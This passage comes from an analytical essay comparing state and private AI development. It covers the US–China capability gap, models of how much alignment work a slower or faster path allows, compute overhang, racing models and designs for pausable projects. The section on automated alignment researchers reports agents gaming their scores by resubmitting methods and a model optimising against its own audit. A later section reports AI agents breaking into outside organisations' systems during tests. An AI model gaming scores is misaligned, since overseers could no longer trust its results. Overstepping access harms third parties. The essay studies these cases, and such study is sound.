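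News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford University's annual AI report put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reported that Stanford's researchers concluded the gap had "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October.

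A gap of a few per cent in test scores can still represent months of work. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points was only about 5% of the top score of 159, yet open models needed four to six months to close it. Judging by the broad tests, China probably trails by about six to eight months in released models. The gap in unreleased models could be larger.

### Why this is a poor experiment

A good experiment would compare a state-run AI industry with a private one that had the same chips and could not copy its work. Private firms lead in both China and the United States, so comparing the two countries mostly means comparing private firms with each other.

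The United States also has about 16 times as much AI compute as China, by 80,000 Hours' estimate, and it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as *From AGI to ASI* estimates, that gap would put China about 14 months behind even if its algorithms were equally good.

Export controls explain only part of that shortage, because Chinese companies also spend less than American ones. Alibaba's 2025 plan averages about $18 billion a year, while Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026. Without the controls, Alibaba would still have bought far fewer chips than Amazon.

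Chinese developers partly narrow the gap with American ones by following them. They can train on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, or use techniques that others have already tested. They can also buy similar training data, read American researchers' posts or steal secrets. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow in these ways.

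Estimates of training compute give some support to this. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, almost six months after GPT-5, and it scored 148 on Epoch AI's index to GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much training compute. At the rates cited in *The Closing Window*, better algorithms would have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7 to 7 over those months. Following the leader could explain the rest of the difference, but so could an error in the estimate of GPT-5's training compute, which Epoch AI calls speculative.

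### Two readings of the record

One reading is that private firms move faster even where the state sets the priorities. China had a national plan and well-funded public laboratories years before ChatGPT, yet a hedge fund, an e-commerce company and some start-ups built most of its best-known models. Officials did not choose DeepSeek to lead the country's AI development. This is good evidence that Chinese companies built competitive language models sooner than public laboratories did.

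China is weaker evidence about what a determined state could do, because Beijing hasn't pooled its chips for a single project. Pooling them wouldn't be enough to overtake the leaders, though. Berg and Ho's estimates imply that the largest American developer has between a fifth and a quarter of US AI compute, so a project with all of China's chips would have a little over a quarter of that developer's compute.

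The other reading is that state support has kept China's AI industry close despite its constraints. Chinese firms have a sixteenth of the compute and a tenth of the revenue, yet they are only months behind. The state pays for chip factories and helps build the power plants that AI will increasingly need. Chessen and Martell pointed to plans for 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and thought China could partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

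But Chinese developers may be this close mostly because they follow American ones. A 16-fold shortage of compute suggests a gap of about 14 months, which is also roughly ChinaTalk's estimate of the gap without American help. Other kinds of state support therefore seem to have done little to narrow the gap, although China might have had even fewer chips without state support. Both figures are too rough to settle this, and state support can also slow developers down. In September 2025 regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, which would help domestic chipmakers but leave AI developers with fewer good chips.

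The coming year may show which of the two readings is correct. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States tightens its controls, American companies crack down on distillation, and Chinese developers adapt to domestic chips that are still maturing. If the gap stayed at six months under those conditions, the case for Chinese industrial policy would be much stronger.

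### Wide application or transformative AI

China's record is limited evidence of how quickly states can build transformative AI, because its government is not clearly trying to build it. Its recent targets are mostly about using AI. The 2025 policy aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a follow-up policy for factories, calls for 1,000 model enterprises. Another follow-up policy aims to coordinate the growth of compute and electricity by 2027. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated both follow-up policies.

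China has also promoted cheap models abroad. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the influence China gains this way may matter as much as who builds the most powerful model. ПРАЙМ's *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg article, reported his view.

Some evidence suggests a larger ambition. The 2017 plan aimed for a first-mover advantage and for basic research that might change the direction of AI. In its 2025 policy, the State Council backed new model designs, very large computing clusters and the use of AI to speed up scientific discovery. It also wanted AI to reshape how people work and live by 2035.

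Widespread use of AI could bring transformative AI closer, since AI can't change the economy until people use it. Mass adoption would also give Chinese developers more revenue and user data. But a country could reach 90% adoption with assistants that answer questions and fill in forms, without automating most cognitive work.

Chinese companies have stated the aim of building AGI more plainly than the state has. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described it as his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the same of Alibaba in February 2025. On the public evidence, the state is pushing hard for AI adoption and independence from foreign chips, while private developers are trying to build AGI. The pace of Chinese AI therefore can't show how quickly a government would build AGI if that were its main goal.

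## How a difference in speed changes the time for alignment work

Estimates of how much sooner one system would build transformative AI than the other range from a few months to several decades. The amount of alignment work done before then depends on the time available, how many researchers and computers are at work, and how much the researchers can learn from the models they have. A later date therefore doesn't guarantee more alignment work, though people who worry about the dangers of AI often assume it does.

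### Adding up the work

If transformative AI arrives after T years, the alignment work done by then is

W(T) = ∫₀ᵀ E(t) × P(t) dt

where E(t) is effort at time t, meaning the staff and compute devoted to alignment, and P(t) is productivity, the useful results from each unit of effort. The formula multiplies the two at every moment and adds up the results.

If productivity stays constant and alignment effort starts at one unit a year and grows by 50% a year, the total work is 5.9 units after three years and 16.3 after five. The two extra years almost triple the total because effort is greatest at the end. Even over three years, the last year accounts for nearly half of the total.

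If the slower path also cuts the growth in effort to 10% a year, five years yield only 6.4 units, about 9% more than the fast path yields in three. The slower path would have to delay transformative AI by about 20 months to match the fast path's total, and by almost seven years to reach 16.3 units.

Alignment research could well grow more slowly if AI development were slower, because AI companies fund a good deal of it and supply the models and chips it needs. If investors lost interest, the companies' alignment budgets would shrink too. A government could choose to keep paying for alignment research whatever the pace of its AI project, but that funding would not be automatic.

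Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a contest between the United States and China could become a race to the bottom on safety practices. That would lower the share of resources spent on alignment, though the total amount could still rise. If a race tripled a laboratory's budget and halved the share for alignment, alignment spending would rise by 50%.

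### Whether early research counts

The productivity of alignment research probably changes as models improve, and people disagree about how much. Some think useful research needs models nearly as capable as the dangerous ones. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but gives the reasons for this view: results from weak models may not hold for stronger ones, and strong models can do some of the research themselves. If this view is right, slowing AI development would also slow alignment research.

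A 2014 essay from the Global Priorities Project, which studied where effort does the most good, gave a more general reason to wait. In its example, someone spends ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learns that another danger mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. The essay called this nearsightedness and judged that specific research done decades early could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

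The same essay gave reasons to start early. An hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later, which in the formula means faster growth in effort. Some research also has to happen in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, and extra staff can't shorten the sequence much. The essay presented this last point as the least certain, since examples from business suggested that such sequences take a couple of years at most.

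Laws and institutions depend more on calendar time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list problems that better machine learning can't solve alone, such as keeping AGI away from people who would misuse it, or reaching an agreement that stops the loser of an AI race from starting a war. Democracies need time to debate and pass laws, and habits and institutions need time to adjust. AI can help people deliberate, but better models don't make a legislature work five times as fast.

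These views are mostly about different kinds of work, so they disagree less than they seem to. The table uses the same three paths to show how much the choice matters for technical research. In the last column, work done before the final year counts for only a tenth.

| Path | All work counts equally | Work before the final year counts a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Three years, effort grows 50% a year | 5.9 | 3.1 |
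| Five years, effort grows 50% a year | 16.3 | 7.2 |
| Five years, effort grows 10% a year | 6.4 | 2.0 |

If early alignment work counts for little and the slower path also leaves the field severely underfunded, the slower path produces a smaller amount of useful research than the faster one, despite its later date. Either five-year path would still allow two more years to develop laws and institutions.

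Alignment work's dependence on advanced models is a weaker objection to slower development than it first appears, because slower development also gives researchers more time with each model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. If a new generation arrives every year instead of every six months, researchers have twice as long with every model, including the last one before transformative AI. With the same effort each month, they do twice as much work at every level of capability.

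A slower pace gives researchers more time with the important models, but a later start does not. A project that begins two years late and then moves at the usual speed only gives them two more years with old models.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI systems can now do some alignment research, which changes both effort and productivity. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an experiment from early 2026 in which nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reported that the copies outperformed human researchers.

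A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and then tried again. It could also see what the other four had found.

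The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed, so raising a model from 60% to 90% on a test closed three-quarters of the gap. Each problem had three to five tests. Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if even one test showed no improvement. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. A monitoring system read the code beforehand and blocked methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.

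Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the ten problems. These methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers tackled, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

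That comparison favors the agents because they could test and revise their methods, while the researchers submitted an idea once. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which scored well by luck. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas closed only 20%, but Anthropic reported that the agents' best method was just 20% better than the best human one.

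Another test came closer to how a company might use such agents. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The model trained on this data closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise scores on the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures, so they probably overstate how close it came to matching the released version.

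Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. The agents made little effort to hide the cheating, and a model that tried harder to score well might be more difficult to catch.

The study covers only failures that a test can measure. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and others, who object that automated researchers can be dangerous where people can't easily check the work, because mistakes go unnoticed. Much of the hardest alignment research is difficult to check, such as finding information that a model has but leaves out of its answers. The study also didn't test whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks.

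Even so, cheap AI research labour could increase the amount of alignment work very quickly. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while running an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips that trained the models. One million dollars would buy about 6,700 hours of human work or 250,000 hours of agent work. Since agents improve with each generation of models, more of the total work would be done in the last years before transformative AI.

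Time would still limit alignment work. Chen and colleagues expect some dangerous behaviour to appear only when models work on their own for days. If each test took five days instead of half an hour, 150 tests run one after another would take about two years instead of three days. A developer could run many at once, but then those tests couldn't build on each other's results.

The same models also speed up the work of making AI more capable, where results are easier to measure. METR estimated a speedup of about 1.7-fold at Anthropic. At that rate, two years of progress would take 14 months, and alignment research would have to run 1.7 times as fast to get as much done in that time.

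### Compute overhang

A slowdown can fail to add time for alignment work if chips accumulate while it lasts. This unused computing capacity, called compute overhang, allows a sudden jump when development resumes. Suppose the largest training run uses one unit of compute, the chips available for such runs grow fivefold a year, and a rule then stops anyone from training a larger model for two years. The table shows the largest run that developers could carry out at each date.

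| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years, when the rule ends | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| Rule, and chip supply grows as before | 1 | 1 | 25 | 125 |
| Rule, and chip supply grows only 1.5-fold a year until it ends | 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 11 |

If chip supply keeps growing, developers can train the 25-unit model as soon as the rule ends, on the same date as they would have without it. Alignment researchers gain a second year with the one-unit model but lose their year with the five-unit model, which is a net loss if late research is the most valuable.

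Better algorithms would make the jump larger. If they kept improving 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would rise about 156-fold at once. Bostrom (2026) adds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that society would have had no chance to adapt to the intermediate models.

The argument fails if the slowdown also cuts chip production. In the bottom row, developers have far fewer chips when the rule ends, and they stay about 18 months behind for as long as growth then continues at its old rate. This is more likely if customers stop paying for AI, because companies would order fewer chips. The objection is strongest for a world that never had a commercial AI boom, where nobody would have built the chip factories. A short legal halt might not reduce orders much, since buyers would expect to use the chips afterwards.

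Testing would also make the increase more gradual. With the usual intermediate models, a 25-fold increase would probably take several months or longer, though developers might skip some of those models if they feared a rival would not wait.

A government that took over an existing AI industry would face a form of overhang even without a slowdown. Pooling rival companies' chips would make the largest training run jump in size, skipping an intermediate step that alignment researchers could have used.

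### A slower approach or a slower final stage

The timing of extra months matters as well as their number. Bostrom distinguishes the years before anyone has a system capable enough to be called AGI from the period between having that system and deploying it widely. He expects moderate safety progress in the first period, because researchers don't yet have the system they need to make safe. Once they do, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, moderate progress again for several years, and very slow progress after that.

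Suppose, as in the earlier example, that effort grows 50% a year and only final-stage work counts in full. A three-year path with a one-year final stage yields 3.1 units. Lengthening the approach by two years raises that to 7.2, as does lengthening the final stage by one year.

Bostrom concludes that small changes to the final stage matter more than equally small changes to the approach to it. In some of his scenarios, hurrying through the approach and then pausing is best. But his rates of safety progress are assumptions, and no direct evidence yet supports the claim that progress will surge once the real system exists.

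He also counts only the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die while waiting for the medical advances he expects from superintelligence. The pauses he prefers are therefore short, often months or a few years. They are longest when safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress, because fast progress soon removes most of the danger and waiting without progress doesn't make AI safer.

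Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives future generations much more weight and still thinks the first few extra years would be the most valuable. He works at Anthropic but wrote only for himself. He put the average person's yearly risk of death at about 0.75%, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. In Gan's model, which assumes a much higher risk from misaligned AI, one extra month can cut that risk by more than this.

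The final stage may also be very short. If AI systems take over most AI research, developers could go from the first AGI to far more capable systems within months. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improving AI probably wouldn't cause such rapid progress, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. If he is right, the period before AGI will be long enough for early research and institutions to matter more.

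### From a few months to several decades

The last table applies these ideas to a range of speed differences. It assumes private firms would need four more years to build transformative AI and that alignment effort grows 50% a year while they work. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling the country's chips would put a national project about a year ahead. For a world without commercial AI, the table uses the earlier case of a state with a flat budget and no private research to draw on, which would need 21 years to make the progress that firms make in four.

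| Path | Years until arrival | All work counts equally | Work before the final year counts a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms, effort grows 50% a year | 4 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| National project with pooled chips, effort grows 50% a year | 3 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| No commercial AI, effort stays flat | 21 | 21 | 3.0 |
| No commercial AI, effort grows 10% a year | 21 | 67 | 13 |

In the example, losing one year removes 35–42% of the alignment work. Adding an Apollo-scale public budget to private spending might bring transformative AI roughly four months sooner, which would remove about 16% of the work if all work counts equally. These losses would be smaller if effort grew more slowly than in the example.

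More spending on alignment could make up for much of a lost year. A national project would do as much technical alignment work in three years as private firms would in four if it gave the work 1.5 to 1.7 times as many people and computers throughout. The share of resources that a project's leaders give alignment may therefore affect technical research more than a difference of a year. But extra spending couldn't make up for lost time in passing laws or negotiating with China. Losing a year would also do more harm if it came out of the final stage.

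A difference of decades would matter much more for laws and institutions, which would have 17 more years to prepare. For technical research, the effect depends on funding. If effort stayed flat for 21 years and early work counted for a tenth as much as later work, those years would produce a smaller amount of useful research than four years of a boom. Effort would have to grow by a little over 3% a year for the longer period to produce more.

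That is modest growth, but perhaps no one would have paid for it. Without commercial AI, officials and donors would have seen few signs of danger, and most of the money that now supports alignment research would not exist. Still, the field was already growing from a small base before the boom. In a 2014 essay, the Global Priorities Project cited surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, and advised people to spend the next decade mainly on recruiting, training and choosing the right problems. With decades to go, that advice would have left time for the technical research. If transformative AI arrives around 2030 instead, researchers will have had only a few years to do the work that the project advised them to postpone.

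## Whether firms or governments could slow down when safety required it

A developer a year ahead of its nearest rival could spend that year on alignment work, but fear of the rival would push it to extend its lead instead.

### How a race trades safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

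A team gets 1 point if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. At e = 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level s, and one considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is εse/μ.
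- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now less safe. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ/(en), and a risk of disaster of 1 − μ/(en)

Every team takes full precautions if μ, the importance of ability relative to precautions in winning the race, is at least as large as enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n). When μ = 1, the least able team taking no precautions ties with the most able team taking full precautions. If enmity is also 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. If enmity is 0.5, the risk is zero with two teams and 60% with five.

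Teams that know more about each other take more risks. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk. The one exception is when each team knows only its own ability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. If ability matters a great deal (μ = 6) and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

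When every team's ability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the hostility between teams, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To win, the runner-up would have to drop its safety below 0.3, which would make winning worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader finish is worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3, so the runner-up has no reason to cut safety that far. A leader can therefore choose more safety when its lead is larger or its rivals are less hostile.

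In the model, each team chooses its safety once, only the first AI matters, and cutting precautions always saves time. Real developers can watch their rivals and change course, which may help them cooperate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can speed up or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading AI model gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

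If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety knowledge, then pauses until that knowledge or the other firm catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Firms can therefore slow down without a government, but only if they believe the danger threatens their own profits.

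Secrecy makes it harder for firms to stay slow, because a firm that hides its best models can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Anthropic kept some of its best models of 2026 private for months. Openness was dangerous in the earlier model because teams couldn't react to one another. In this one, a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, and that threat helps keep both slow.

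*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* examines how players behave in a simple race. In theory, if two players had to choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, both would be unsafe when unsafe play carried less than about a 52% chance of disaster. Above 92% both would be safe, and between the two figures either outcome would be stable. In the experiment, falling behind led players to make unsafe choices, though this finding was exploratory. If companies behave the same way, the greatest danger may come from developers trying to catch up.

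### What companies did in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. Each company then paused some of its training or testing, mostly for a few weeks. So companies can pause some work when something has visibly gone wrong, even while competing hard. But each company chose what to stop and when to resume, and Anthropic still trained three new internal models between July and October.

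In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Its new policy called for a pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what the racing model predicts when competitors know each other's abilities, since a company with a small lead could lose it by taking more safety precautions.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development to give safety research and institutions perhaps an extra year or two to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh describe these appeals and also cite critics who warned that government intervention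 might mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

Gan's model of three competing laboratories suggests that a common rule able to delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months would lengthen the period from 18 months to 30 and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. A laboratory that slowed down alone would achieve much less. If one cut its research to the level that would be best for all three together, the others would cut theirs only from 50% of their compute to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as a rule that bound everyone would achieve.

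Gan's model also shows why the laboratories don't slow down by themselves. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the total hazard, meaning the danger added up over the whole period, by at least 8.3 percentage points. Acting together, the three laboratories would accept a month that cut it by only 0.25 points. Most of the difference arises because each laboratory fears losing commercial leadership, and a smaller part because each counts only a third of the danger it creates. However, Gan set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would spend half their compute on research, so the size of the gap partly reflects that assumption.

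On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and lets each company choose its own speed. It might still reduce risk if audits led companies to do more safety work. In Gan's model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, even though the laboratories respond by racing faster.

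The appeals continued after the accord. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in the autumn that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves, according to Common Dreams. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Congress had not passed it by the start of December.

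### What a pause would cost a company

An opinion piece in Common Dreams argued that Anthropic's computing contracts, most of which it can't cancel, give it a powerful incentive against any pause. But the contracts are a stronger reason to keep selling than to keep training. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve in the third quarter of 2026, so it could have moved chips from research to paying customers and earned more for a while. It would have lost customers later, when rivals released better models.

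The same article warned that selling shares to the public would make slowing down harder, because pension funds and index funds would hold the shares, giving tens of millions of households a reason to oppose limits on development. It proposed that Congress require any frontier developer to obtain a federal licence before going public. The licence would include a power to pause training that no computing contract could override.

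Legal duties to shareholders are probably a smaller obstacle to slowing down than investors' expectations. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that American law gives boards considerable freedom to weigh things other than immediate profit. Public benefit corporations such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have a social purpose written into their charters, have even more freedom. But directors who use that freedom still need investors to pay for the next model.

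Companies could share the cost by pausing together, but competition law makes them wary because an agreement among rivals to hold back new models could look like a cartel restricting output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that even a small chance of prosecution may deter companies, and proposed new laws or official guidance to protect cooperation on safety. One agreement he discussed was a joint pause if a model crossed a set danger threshold.

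OpenAI's charter makes an unusual promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival meets these conditions, and the leading companies were still competing in late 2026.

### A single national project

A national project would have no rival at home, and in the racing model a team with no rivals has no reason to cut back on safety. The project could also stop training without losing customers or breaching a contract with investors.

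But the project would probably still have a foreign rival, and governments may be more hostile to each other than companies are. In the simplest racing model, with μ = 1 and five firms whose enmity is 0.5, the risk of disaster is 60%. If the firms merged and faced one foreign project with the same enmity, the risk would fall to zero. If enmity rose to 1 because governments were now racing, the risk would fall only to 50%.

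American leaders have often described AI as a race against China. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they think China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States has more room to slow down than its leaders say. A national project might use up that room if China responded by speeding up, as Hadshar and Davidson expected.

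Either government would also struggle to tell how far ahead or behind it was. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems are harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of their abilities are often wrong. A government that couldn't measure its lead might assume the worst and keep going. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI.

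The Manhattan Project suggests that a state-directed programme can be hard to stop. It tested its first bomb ten weeks after Germany, its original rival, surrendered, and few outsiders knew enough to ask why it was continuing. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the project, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after becoming president.

A military project could also find it hard to slow down. Its supporters would have justified its cost by the need to win, and secrecy would keep critics from seeing evidence that it had become too dangerous.

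### Designing a project that could stop

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, took no position on whether the US government should run such a project, but asked how to make one safer. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven features:

- reporting rules and protected channels that bring warnings quickly to the project's leaders
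- danger thresholds at which work must stop, and checkpoints where staff must show that it is safe to continue
- a board of technical experts with legal power to block new models
- internal auditors, and a risk team separate from the people who manage the risks
- a group that follows foreign AI projects and prepares for diplomatic crises
- a programme to develop ways of checking that other countries comply with a treaty
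- limits on how much research AI systems may do without people

Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, when a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever effective compute had grown by a set amount. Company policies at the time called for new tests after a twofold increase at OpenAI, a fourfold increase at Anthropic and a sixfold increase at Google DeepMind. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, those thresholds would require tests roughly every four, seven and nine months. A project that pooled the country's chips would pass the twofold and fourfold thresholds almost immediately.

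For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggested a system like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggested letting staff who disagreed with their managers raise concerns anonymously through a representative.

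Fast warnings help only if leaders are willing to act on them. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted the project to keep the option of abandoning its race to AGI if it found strong evidence that it couldn't build AGI safely. She also thought stopping autocratic states from gaining dominance through AI should be a key American priority, and in a crisis the two aims would conflict. The board would probably matter most, because Congress would give it powers that the project's leaders couldn't easily remove. But Congress would have to pass that law at the start, when the urgency was greatest and there was the least evidence of danger.

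### Private companies that a government can stop

A government doesn't need to own AI developers to stop them. In Bostrom's "open global investment" model, one or more companies build AGI, people and governments around the world can buy their shares, and the host government sets the rules. He thinks the current system is already roughly like this.

The host government could block a dangerous product or halt work on more advanced models until they met its standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the companies, seize their assets or impose special taxes on them. Bostrom hopes that foreign governments would have less reason to race if they owned part of the leading company. He suggests, for example, that one country might own up to 20%.

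He leaves open whether there should be one company or several. With several, a domestic rival might sell a harmful product that one company held back. A government rule binding all of them would prevent this, so the number of companies matters most when the government is unwilling to act.

As the warning about pension funds shows, the model has a weakness. Wide share ownership protects the company because powerful people and governments would lose money if anyone seized it, but they would also lose money in a pause. Bostrom also suggests spreading data centres across several countries to make seizure harder, which would leave part of the company's compute beyond the host government's direct reach.

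Governments have a practical way to enforce a pause, because advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips that few companies can make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while the nuclear goods that governments already control have six to 59 manufacturers each. A government could refuse chips to any developer that broke its rules.

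Belfield also proposed that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project with companies. The project would start with a pilot, gradually absorb the remaining projects and later seek agreements with adversaries. It would have less reason to race than a purely American project because most of its potential rivals would be partners. But he expected institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build, which may be too slow if a pause becomes necessary in the next few years.

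### Who pays to prevent extinction

A rough calculation supports Lovely's claim that governments are more likely than firms to pay to reduce extinction risk. Suppose a government values preventing one death at $10 million, a little less than American agencies do. For 340 million Americans, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth $3.4 trillion. The same reduction would protect only $1.4 billion of the value of a company worth $1.4 trillion. The company's shareholders would also want to survive, but the share price doesn't measure that.

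The calculation shows what a government should be willing to pay, but governments often pay much less. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more public spending on preventing catastrophes, even without counting future generations. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the politician Andrew Leigh explained that markets and governments are both likely to spend too little because many of the people who would benefit live in other countries or haven't been born yet, so they can't buy the product or vote for the policy.

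The Soviet record, which a sceptical reader raised against Lovely, also weakens his claim. In 1980 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its GDP on research than the United States did, yet it had serious accidents without shareholders pressing it to take risks. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and in 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl.

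The examples are weaker evidence about democracies, where voters, courts and journalists can expose a danger and force a government to spend money on it. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, and the state did not admit the real cause until the 1990s. A secret national AI project would remove some of the same checks, even in a democracy.
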